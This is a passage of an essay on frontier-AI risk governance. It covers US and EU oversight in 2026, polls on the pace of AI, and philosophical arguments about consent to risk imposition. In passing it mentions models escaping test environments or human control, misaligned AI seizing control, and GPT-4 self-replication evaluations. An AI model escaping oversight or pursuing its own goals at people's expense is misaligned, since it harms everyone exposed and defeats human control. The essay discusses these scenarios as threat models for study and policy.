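# Representing people who bear technological risks they never agreed to, and what it would take for frontier AI

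## Who decides about frontier AI and who bears the risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program and analyse documents, whereas older systems did a single job. The definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so last year's frontier model may no longer qualify. Few companies, known as developers, train these models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead, while Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI build at or near the frontier.

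The risks of frontier AI reach far beyond the companies that build it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, divides them into misuse (someone uses a model to attack a computer network or to help make a weapon), malfunction (a model behaves in harmful ways, at worst escaping human control) and systemic risks such as mass job loss. Exposed people are those who would be harmed if a risk came true, whether or not they make the decisions or benefit from them. A risk imposition is an act that raises someone else's chance of harm. Medical trials, dams and power stations have long imposed risks too, and societies have built procedures that give the exposed people some say. Frontier AI has hardly any such procedures, although it can expose most of the world's population.

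### The decisions that create risk

People often talk about "developing AI" as if it were one choice. It is a string of choices, and different people make them.

| Decision | How it creates risk | Who makes it in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | The new model may turn out to have dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking | The developer's leadership |
| Using a model inside the company | Staff rely on the model, and may give it access to internal systems, before outsiders have examined it | The developer's leadership |
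| Testing a model | Testers may miss a fault, or the model may get out of the test environment | The developer, with evaluators it invites and government testers it works with |
| Releasing a model | Customers, criminals among them, gain its abilities | The developer, though the US government has held releases back and the European Commission can restrict them in the EU |
| Setting the pace of development | Safeguards and laws have less time to catch up | Nobody alone: the pace follows from what rival developers and rival governments do |

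The public has no formal part in the first two decisions. Customers can stop paying and shareholders can vote, but being exposed to the risk gives a person neither power. Testing is more open than it was. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. But these outsiders only advise, and the company still decides what result would be bad enough to stop a launch. Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang (2026) object in their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government when the labs engage them and define the thresholds they use. People exposed to the risk have the same reason to doubt these evaluations.

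The people closest to the decision about how fast frontier AI should advance say they cannot make it. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and within hours OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Yet each company fears falling behind the others, and the American and Chinese governments fear falling behind each other. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for that reason. The developers may still coordinate, and OpenAI's leaders have since proposed agreed limits on capability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Such a deal would let the companies set the pace for everyone without consulting anyone else.

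### What the US government can do

The US government's earlier arrangements with AI companies were limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover other frontier companies or provide for telling the public about the tests.

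In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, federal agencies develop a classified test of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. The order describes this process as a "voluntary framework" and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

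For exposed people the order offers little to hold on to. The test concerns cyber abilities, so a model that threatened millions of jobs would not be a covered model on that account. The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. (That clause is routine in executive orders, so it is no sign of special hostility to the public.)

Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the government took a much stronger measure. It used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners, to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic responded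 by switching off both models for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood the cause to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and it called the weaknesses exposed by that method minor and already known. This is Anthropic's account, and the government views the danger differently. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

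In the same weeks, OpenAI began launching GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it started on 26 June with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The news site Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a progressive policy institute hostile to the administration, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in all but name. The Congressional Research Service, explaining the order's text, says the approach stops short of formal licensing. Both descriptions fit, because the text requires nothing, yet two leading developers changed what they offered the public after officials told or asked them to. Under an ordinary licensing law, the criteria would at least be public and a refused company could appeal. Anthropic asked for something close to that in its statement, accepting that government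 should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

The public has barely been involved in the White House framework for testing AI models. The White House finalised the framework in August and had not released it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still could not tell which models it covered or who had access to it. Large developers had read it by then, but open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to run, were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September.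 But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The secrecy follows from the legal route the June order takes. When a US agency makes a rule, it normally publishes a draft, takes public comments, and must answer the significant ones or risk losing in court. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass that process. The Commerce Department has a specialist AI testing centre with some independence, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Elections still give Americans real, if indirect, control over the president and Congress, but they happen every two or four years, while new frontier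 models come out every few weeks.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's powers rest on a published law, the AI Act, which the elected European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

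Europeans can therefore read the rules, whereas Americans cannot read the framework. The Act also gives Europeans a modest formal channel for complaints. Article 85 lets any person complain to a national authority about a breach, and Article 89 lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain about its provider. A complaint can address whether a developer broke the rules, but it gives nobody a vote on whether a model that follows them should exist. People outside the EU, who may be just as exposed, had no say in writing the rules.

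### Deciding, benefiting and being exposed

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), drawing on earlier philosophy of risk, distinguish three roles in any risk. The decision-maker chooses whether to take the risk or how to manage it, the beneficiary gains from it, and the risk-exposed person is harmed if it goes wrong. Someone who climbs a mountain alone for pleasure holds all three roles, so other people have little reason to object.

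In everyday life, the person who makes a decision, the person who bears the risk and the person who benefits can be different people. When a mother guarantees the rent on her son's flat, she decides to sign and pays if he does not, but he gets the flat. This arrangement raises little concern because she chose to take on the risk.

The split between who decides, who benefits and who bears the risk is more troubling with robotaxis, which are self-driving cars that carry passengers. The company that develops and runs the cars decides how they drive. Passengers benefit and share the danger, but they chose to get in. A cyclist on the same street did not agree to the risk. The cyclist cannot keep the cars off the road except by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits what the company may decide about the cyclist's safety. Douglas and colleagues, following the philosophers Maheshwari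 and Nyholm, call this a dominating risk imposition. A risk imposition is dominating when the exposed person depends on the decision-maker, the decision-maker has more power, and that power is arbitrary, meaning that no effective rules known to everyone concerned constrain it.

Most people are in roughly the same position with frontier AI as the cyclist is with the robotaxi. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, a patient whose operation is cancelled as a result may never have used AI. The developer decided to release the model and earns money from it. The unpublished American framework also does not meet Douglas and colleagues' condition that a rule be known to everyone. Even if the framework is strict, the people exposed to the risk cannot find out what it requires or whether anyone is following it.

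Many people exposed to the risks of frontier AI also benefit from it. Anthropic counted Fable 5's users in the hundreds of millions, and people who never use a model may gain from medicines or software that it helps to produce. Developers' leaders also share the worst risks, since a model that escaped human control would endanger its makers too. But neither the benefits nor the shared risk gives other people a say in developers' decisions. Passengers in a speeding car can object that they weren't consulted, even though the driver shares the danger and may get them home sooner.

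The US government does not fit the role of neutral referee very well, so it cannot easily fill this gap. Douglas and colleagues describe an "adjudicatory" relationship, in which a regulator hands out benefits and risks without receiving either. But the June order names American "global AI dominance" among its aims, which means the government also benefits if its own country's developers win.

### What polls say about the pace

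In a September 2026 poll of US adults, 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as worded in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose "too fast", by 76% to 54%. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September from a randomly sampled panel that represents the country's households. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the margin of error as 2.9 percentage points.

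Other pollsters got similar results with different questions:

- The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* covers a survey of US adults on 17–23 February 2026. It found 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "about the right pace" and 2% for "too slowly", with 16% "not sure".
- In a poll for *The Economist* at the end of May, YouGov (2026) found 22% for "about the right pace" and 1% for too slow, with majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) answering that AI was advancing too quickly. A similar question earlier that month had drawn 71% for too fast.
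- Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports on registered voters only, and the question was about the *use* of AI. Six in ten thought it was moving too quickly.

Question wording affects the results somewhat. Pew's figures include a sizeable "not sure" group and AP-NORC's leave almost no room for one, yet the "too fast" share is nearly the same in both. The undecided may come mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen "about right", though the surveys were seven months apart and something else may have changed. The gap between the parties is 22 points in one poll and 5 in the other, too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion. Some questions also sound similar but measure something else. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a slight majority found AI's development faster than they had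 *expected*, which respondents could say whether they were delighted or frightened.

### Why a poll answer is not yet a say

In several polls, a clear majority of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but holding that opinion does not mean they have taken part in deciding its pace.

A developer cannot learn from the answer "too fast" which training run to postpone, for how long, or what the respondent would give up for the delay. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important that government keep AI under human control, and about half thought it highly important to promote technological innovation. Some of them must have said both, and they were not asked to choose. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls provide "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals. Respondents also answer on the spot, with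 whatever they know, although deliberative polls, which survey a random sample before and after its members study and discuss a question, are meant to address that. All of these polls questioned Americans, who are a small part of the people exposed to the risks.

The larger problem is that no one has to act on poll results. In an AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of the president's handling of AI, and he can still continue as before. Voters could punish him or his party, but 39% of adults in the same poll trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, so they have no obvious way to vote on the issue.

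A poll has no binding force, because the decision-maker may ignore the public's answer. A process has more binding force if the decision-maker must reply to the answer, more still if they must be ready to justify their decision in court, and the most if they must obey the answer. The public has a veto if the decision-maker must obey when the answer is no.

Four mechanisms from outside AI have tried to give exposed people more than a poll does, with very different amounts of binding force:

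- Informed consent is a person's free and informed permission, with the right to refuse, and medical researchers have adapted it for whole communities.
- An environmental impact statement is a published account of a project's expected effects and alternatives, which the deciding agency must prepare before it acts.
- A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.
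- An office for future generations speaks for people who cannot choose or dismiss a representative because they are not yet born.

Whether people exposed to a risk are owed a veto or only a hearing depends on whether they have a right not to be exposed to it without their agreement.

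## Whether people must agree before they are put at risk

Most people think it wrong to gamble with a stranger's life without asking. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, brings that charge against AI companies, accusing them of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. Spelled out, the charge rests on four premises:

1. Everyone has a claim that others not put them at risk. Unless a person gives up the claim by agreeing to the risk, it yields only to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.
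2. Developers of frontier AI expose everyone to serious risk.
3. The exposed people have not agreed.
4. No such equitable system exists for frontier AI.

If all four are true, developers wrong the people they expose, even if the catastrophe never comes.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson first proposed the rule about equitable systems in 2003 and presented it again in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). The rule does not require consent. Consent matters separately, because people can give up a claim. For example, a patient who agrees to surgery lets the surgeon do something that would otherwise be an assault.

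### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) starts from a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of ending in a crash that kills all four people in the car. The passenger says no, as nearly anyone would.

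Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. The two cases differ in three ways, and Häggström thinks each gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has. The passenger knows the odds of the jump, whereas nobody has a reliable estimate for a new AI model. The stakes are also far larger, since GPT-5 might do much more good than saving five minutes but might also endanger eight billion lives. Finally, the driver asks his passenger first, while Altman does not ask the people he might endanger.

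The taxi comparison is harder to apply to asking for agreement. In the taxi, a single "no" settles the matter and the car only has to wait, but among eight billion people somebody will always say no. The case supports a duty to ask, but it doesn't establish what should happen when people give different answers.

GPT-5 and several successors have since come out and humanity has survived, but that doesn't show that releasing GPT-5 was right. Hansson describes an engineer who decides not to reinforce a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing under one very heavy transport. The bridge holds, but few people would say this makes her decision right, because it should be judged by what she could know beforehand.

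### A right against risk

A case in Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* suggests that someone can be wronged by a risk that never results in harm. One person plays Russian roulette on another, who is asleep. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Even so, a bystander could rightly have used force to prevent the act, a court could rightly punish it, and no amount of enjoyment would justify it. Smith treats these as signs that the player infringed a right.

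Some philosophers deny that a risk is itself a harm. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, recounts an argument by Stephen Perry about a toxin that gives a quarter of the men in a workplace a severe respiratory disease. Whether a particular man falls ill depends on his body. The 25% figure describes the group and reflects the fact that nobody knows which men will fall ill, so the risk itself does not make any one man worse off. Perry nonetheless thinks that exposing the men can infringe their rights, because people with a strong interest in not being harmed also have an interest in protecting that interest.

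A right against being put at risk is hard to uphold because nearly everything people do endangers somebody. A man who makes toast might start a fire that kills his neighbour. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely harm must be before imposing the risk violates a person's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may make toast or drive a car. Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two solutions. Either the right covers only risks above some threshold, or it covers all risks but others may sometimes override it.

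Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote extensively on rights and risk, held that avoiding paralysis would take a threshold, according to an account from Stockholm University. Smith describes two cases that go wrong under one:

- Suppose the right begins at a risk of one in 500,000. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers at random, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, so he has infringed no right. Yet he has plainly wronged the stranger.
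- A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between the two figures favours the river. But if the risks are independent, the chance of harming at least one person there is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

Nozick's more basic objection, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), is that people who believe in rights have no principled way to decide how probable a harm must be before risking it violates someone's rights. They hold that stealing even a pin is a violation, so they set no minimum size for a certain harm that could justify setting a minimum probability.

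The other solution uses Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who acts against a right infringes it, but violates it only if the act is also impermissible. A man who falls ill and takes a stranger's medicine to save his own life infringes the stranger's property right but does nothing impermissible. The philosopher David McCarthy uses this distinction to defend a right against every risk, however slight. On his view, the man making toast infringes his neighbour's right but does not violate it, because his reasons outweigh the right. Smith finds this jarring, since a right that can be outweighed by someone's wish for toast is worth very little.

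Hansson instead starts with the familiar rule from risk analysis that a risk is acceptable if its total benefits outweigh its total harms, and revises it step by step. Under that rule, people living beside a polluting factory must put up with the danger whenever the rest of the country gains enough. So Hansson tries requiring that the risk benefit each exposed person more than it harms her. That would rule out driving, because a person in Stockholm gains nothing from the strangers who drive there. He therefore allows people to expose each other to a risk such as driving if each gains more from being allowed to drive than she loses from the danger.

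A rule based on shared risks still allows people to exchange only the same kind of risk. But a woman may live near a factory whose product she never uses, and use the product of a distant factory whose neighbours buy from the factory near her. To allow such exchanges, Hansson widens the rule to permit exposing a person to risk as part of any social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A society could meet this condition even if its lower class did all the dangerous work and was barely better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore finally adds that the system must be equitable, so that each exposed person receives a fair share of its benefits.

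This rule handles the hard cases better than a threshold does. It permits making toast and driving, because everyone gains from living where others may do the same, but forbids firing a revolver at a sleeping neighbour, however small the chance of harm, because nobody gains from living where that is allowed. The paralysis problem therefore defeats an absolute right against risk but not Hansson's weaker claim. Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and he doesn't settle what a person's situation should be compared with when asking whether the system works to her advantage. She might be better off than in a world without AI but worse off than in one where developers moved more slowly.

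Developers have rights too. Steigleder argues that people are entitled, within limits, to act in ways that endanger others, because a general ban on risky action would take away too much freedom. This argument justifies driving and cooking, but it is a much weaker justification for training a frontier model, because hardly anyone needs to train one to lead a life of their own.

### How serious the risk is

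Häggström's case for extreme risk has three parts. Machines could come to far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control of the world. This could happen fairly soon, which he regards as the most debatable part. Unless developers align such a machine, meaning they give it the goals they intend, it may pursue its own goals at people's expense. He judges the present risk of extinction to be well into double-digit percentages, and cites a 2023 interview in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei put it between 10% and 25%.

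*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathers the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and misaligned AI. When asked to assume that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts still put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five of them. According to the study, many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

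These figures are less reliable than they appear. The study acknowledges that biases may have inflated some answers, and it found the answers consistent with forecasting platforms only to within an order of magnitude, so a forecast of 1% would count as consistent with an expert's 10%. The figures also aren't estimates of human extinction, so they cannot confirm Häggström's.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. They reject the view that superintelligence will transform society by itself, whatever the obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had already likened AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), and argued against treating it as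 something like a separate species. If they are right about the speed of change, a dangerous new ability will take time to spread, which gives people time to prepare.

However, Kapoor and colleagues do not say that the risk is small. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They disagree with Häggström mainly about whether AI could seize control of the world, and much less about whether it brings serious danger.

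The second premise is easiest to defend, then, if serious risk means harms such as large cyberattacks and mass job loss. But these harms fall unevenly, which makes it harder to defend the word "everyone". A bank clerk in London is more exposed to an attack on the banks than a subsistence farmer is. Extinction would affect everyone, but its likelihood is disputed.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk does not excuse the people who impose it. Hansson imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks permission to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because he needs more proof when his life is at stake. He adds that when experts give an exact probability, the chance that they are wrong may be the larger part of the danger for everyone else.

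Häggström therefore puts the burden of proof on developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy, and he finds that they have not done so. He recalls that Manhattan Project physicists studied whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and recommended further work, but the first test went ahead anyway. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, called for further research, and released the model.

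### Small probabilities and many releases

Häggström tests whether the argument depends on a high estimate of the risk by trying a very low one. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He leaves out future people, who would raise the total enormously, because he thinks the danger to those now living is reason enough to act.

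Häggström also doubts the calculation, which multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss. It resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh everything else, and decision theorists still disagree about when such reasoning is sound. He takes the 8,000 deaths seriously, but he will not say that they alone rule out a release, or how large the benefits would have to be to justify it.

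Hansson's work gives a more specific reason for doubt. Expected values are a good guide where many similar events average out. If a seat-belt law should cut a region's road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people a year will live because of it. This averaging doesn't happen when a single event could kill everyone. The release will kill either nobody in this way or all 8 billion people, so 8,000 deaths is not a possible result.

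The same risk looks small for each individual, because a one-in-a-million chance of death is at or below the limits most often proposed for lethal risks worth worrying about, which Hansson gives as one in 100,000 and one in a million. For risks this small, it matters a great deal whether one adds up everyone's risk or considers each person separately. It doesn't matter at 10%, or even 1%, because each person's own risk is then at least a thousand times the usual limits. The charge against developers then no longer depends on the disputed step of multiplying each person's risk by the number of people exposed.

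The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate. If every release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. That chance is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, when extinction becomes more likely than survival.

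The total depends on the assumption that the risks are independent. If the 2% instead reflects doubt about something all the models share, such as whether current training methods can produce a hostile AI at all, each harmless release is some evidence that the next similar one will be harmless too, and the total grows more slowly. But later models are also more capable, which could raise their risk. Keeping the total at 2% across 35 equally risky releases would require limiting the risk of each to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. No developer can enforce that total alone, since its rivals' releases add to it.

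Aaronson's 2% is also the limit of only one person. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 has no reason to be bound by it, and the number alone is no basis for deciding whose limit should prevail.

### Whether people have already agreed

No AI developer has asked the world's population for permission, but people can agree to a risk without explicitly saying yes. Less direct forms of consent have been discussed in the debate over geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, for instance, would affect everyone, and nobody could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a leading set of proposed rules for the field, researchers should notify and consult the people affected and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* examines explicit, implied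 and hypothetical consent.

**Explicit consent** is stated agreement from someone who understands the question and is free to refuse. Wong thinks it is practically impossible to obtain for geoengineering. There are too many people to ask, and some are not yet born. The science is too uncertain for anyone to be properly informed, and agreement is hardly voluntary if people cannot opt out. All of this is also true of frontier AI. The closest thing to explicit consent is a user accepting a chatbot's terms of service, but that is a contract about a product and does not cover the danger that a stranger will use the same model to attack a hospital.

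**Implied consent** is inferred from what people do in a similar situation. If people already accept one technology, the reasoning goes, they accept another that is no riskier. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter accepts certain risks, such as a wrong answer, but Wong's objections to implied consent are enough to block the inference that they also accept frontier AI's other risks. That inference works only if both sets of risks can be measured on one scale, and if people would apply the values they act on as customers to public decisions. Whoever claims to know the right scale could also end up consenting on everyone else's behalf.

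A simpler objection in the case of chatbots is that using one cannot show that a person accepts the risk of a catastrophe, because giving it up would leave them just as exposed.

**Hypothetical consent** is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and did not know what position in society they would occupy. It is easy to obtain because nobody has to be asked, but the standard objection is that people are not bound by an agreement they never made. The outcome also depends on how the philosopher assumes the imagined people treat risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts John Rawls, whose imagined choosers make the worst position in society as good as possible, with John Harsanyi, whose choosers maximise expected benefit. If frontier AI might kill everyone, choosers as cautious as Rawls's would presumably reject it, unless going without it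 threatened something just as bad, while Harsanyi's would accept it if the benefits were large enough.

Voting is harder to dismiss as a form of consent, because voters make an actual choice and hand later decisions to the people they elect. Wong accepts that hypothetical consent to the institutions may be enough for those who favour representative democracy, and warns against concluding that geoengineering is undemocratic merely because people cannot decide on it directly. Wong also describes how Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer wanted informed consent for geoengineering research in 2009, but had replaced that requirement with political legitimacy by 2013. Under this standard, institutions may make the decision provided they represent all the affected people and respect their moral rights.

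No institution that decides about frontier AI meets that standard. American voters choose the president who can hold back a release, but a Kenyan or an Indonesian exposed to the same model has no vote. Häggström argues that even within one country, democratic consent would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who know the subject well, and he saw neither in 2025. Since many Americans trust neither party on AI, a vote for either one is little evidence of whether they accept the risk. The premise that people have not agreed therefore holds under all three meanings of agreement.

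### Whether the benefits make it fair

A developer could concede all this and still deny wronging anyone. Under Hansson's rule, drivers may endanger people who never agreed to it, because the system works to those people's advantage. Frontier AI may also benefit the people it endangers. Its supporters expect it to bring new medicines and faster economic growth, and Aaronson adds that it might save humanity from other threats to its survival.

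Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that people do not have to choose between gambling on superintelligence now and losing its benefits for good. Ordinary medical research can continue without superintelligence, and narrow AI tools can speed it up. They concede that people who might have been cured would die because of a delay, but argue that superintelligence would kill the same people. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure, and certainly nobody has asked the families.

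Much of this reply depends on believing that rushing to superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal. Someone who puts the danger at 1% cannot dismiss the patients who would die during a delay. The point about asking people first is stronger because it holds at any probability. A dying woman may reasonably accept a very large risk to her own life for the chance of a cure, but she cannot consent for her neighbour.

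Whether the present system works to each person's advantage depends on what it is compared with, which Hansson left open. Compared with a world without frontier AI, many people probably gain from the present system if the risk of extinction is low. But if slower development would bring most of the same medicines at much less risk, the present system leaves them worse off than slower development would. The argument remains unsettled because it depends on how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would reduce that danger.

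Fairness is easier to judge. A driver who endangers others today is a pedestrian tomorrow, and nearly any adult can get a licence, but hardly anyone can train a frontier model. Other people's factories and power stations put a developer's staff at risk too, so the developer might argue that AI is just another part of the exchange of risks Hansson describes. But those industries work under rules. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists what protects people in safety-critical industries: enforced mandatory standards, legal liability, and a public that expects low risk. For AI it describes comparable mechanisms as "nascent or absent", which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse. In Europe, "nascent" is more accurate now that the European Commission can fine developers and restrict their models.

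No rule governs how the gains are shared, either. Even if AI goes well, Häggström expects it to severely disrupt the labour market. A translator may lose her living to a model while the developer's shareholders profit, and nothing guarantees her a fair share of the proceeds.

The premise that no equitable system exists is therefore true at present, but changes to institutions could make it false. Governments could make developers pay for the harm they cause, enforce safety standards and spread the gains. If they did all that, and the system then worked to everyone's advantage, developers could expose people to risk without their agreement and without wronging them. So the argument does not show that building frontier AI is wrong in itself.

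### Why everyone cannot have a veto

Until such a system exists, consent is the remaining way to make the risk permissible. The familiar model of consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the requirement gives a single non-expert patient or research participant a veto. In 2006 Hansson objected that this model does not carry over to groups. He argued that nobody can list precisely the people an engineering project will affect, so nobody can know whose consent to seek, and that giving each of them a veto is unrealistic.

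Häggström thinks it is bad either to give everyone a veto or to deny them one. If every person can refuse, large projects stop, and so does the technical progress that has made societies rich. If they cannot, some people will bear risks they never accepted. Hansson thinks it wrong to call that procedure informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

Individual vetoes would not even guarantee safety. If every course of action puts somebody at risk, vetoes rule them all out, including doing nothing. Hansson imagines one resident vetoing another's car, and the other vetoing the first one's coal fire, until the whole society is at a stalemate. The same would happen with frontier AI. A cyclist worried about rogue AI could veto the next model, and a patient waiting for a drug that the model might help discover could veto the delay.

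Hansson's remaining objection, which he considered the most important, is that informed consent lets people accept or reject a finished proposal but gives them no part in working out the alternatives. This matters for frontier AI, where the useful options, such as a later release date, a smaller group of users or stronger safeguards, lie between releasing a model and banning it.

In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) reaches a similar view by comparing the two fields. Patients seldom dispute the aim of a treatment, which is their health, but people do dispute the aims of technology. Campaigners dismissed new mobile-phone masts, for example, as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Medical researchers also test new products under controlled conditions, while most technologies enter society with their risks less well known. Asveld concludes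 that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than medical consent, one that lets people discuss whether the technology is needed at all, and that each individual should have less power to decide than a patient has.

Häggström's fallback is "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". This is more than consultation because the population can refuse, and no single person can block everyone else. People who vote against the risk have not consented to it even if the majority has, but the vote's legitimacy can give them a reason to accept the result. That reason is weaker the more a person stands to lose, and a vote in one country gives no such reason to people in another.

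### When a refusal might not count

Some people may lack the standing to refuse a risk. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) argue that people's refusal of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, can be overridden when they are the main contributors to the emissions that make the intervention necessary. On this view, a country that contributed most to warming would have little authority to forbid it.

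Applied to frontier AI, this principle does not entitle developers to override the public's refusal. The cyclist and the hospital patient did not create the danger, so they have done nothing to lose their right to refuse. If anything, the principle weakens the position of developers and the governments that urge them on. Because they did most to create the risk, they would have weak grounds for refusing a slowdown or compulsory safeguards proposed by other countries. The comparison with emissions is imperfect, because emissions can be measured and traced to countries, while responsibility for the AI race is much harder to divide.

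The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's *The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* (2013) considers a challenge to people who worry about justice: if the most vulnerable countries, facing catastrophe, begged richer ones to alter the climate, who could refuse them? People with incurable diseases might make the same appeal for faster AI. Their need is a strong reason to include them in the decision, and a reason not to treat caution as the option that harms nobody. But it doesn't entitle them, or a developer speaking in their name, to decide for everyone else, including people who refuse the risk.

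Developers wrong the people they expose to serious risk if they proceed without either a fair system that works to those people's advantage or a collective decision in which those people could have refused. Developers today proceed without either. Proceeding without each person's permission is not wrong in itself, since no society could function if it required everyone's permission. But when a risk could kill people who have no way to avoid it, those people are owed the power to refuse it collectively, not just a chance to be heard.

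## How medical research seeks a community's agreement

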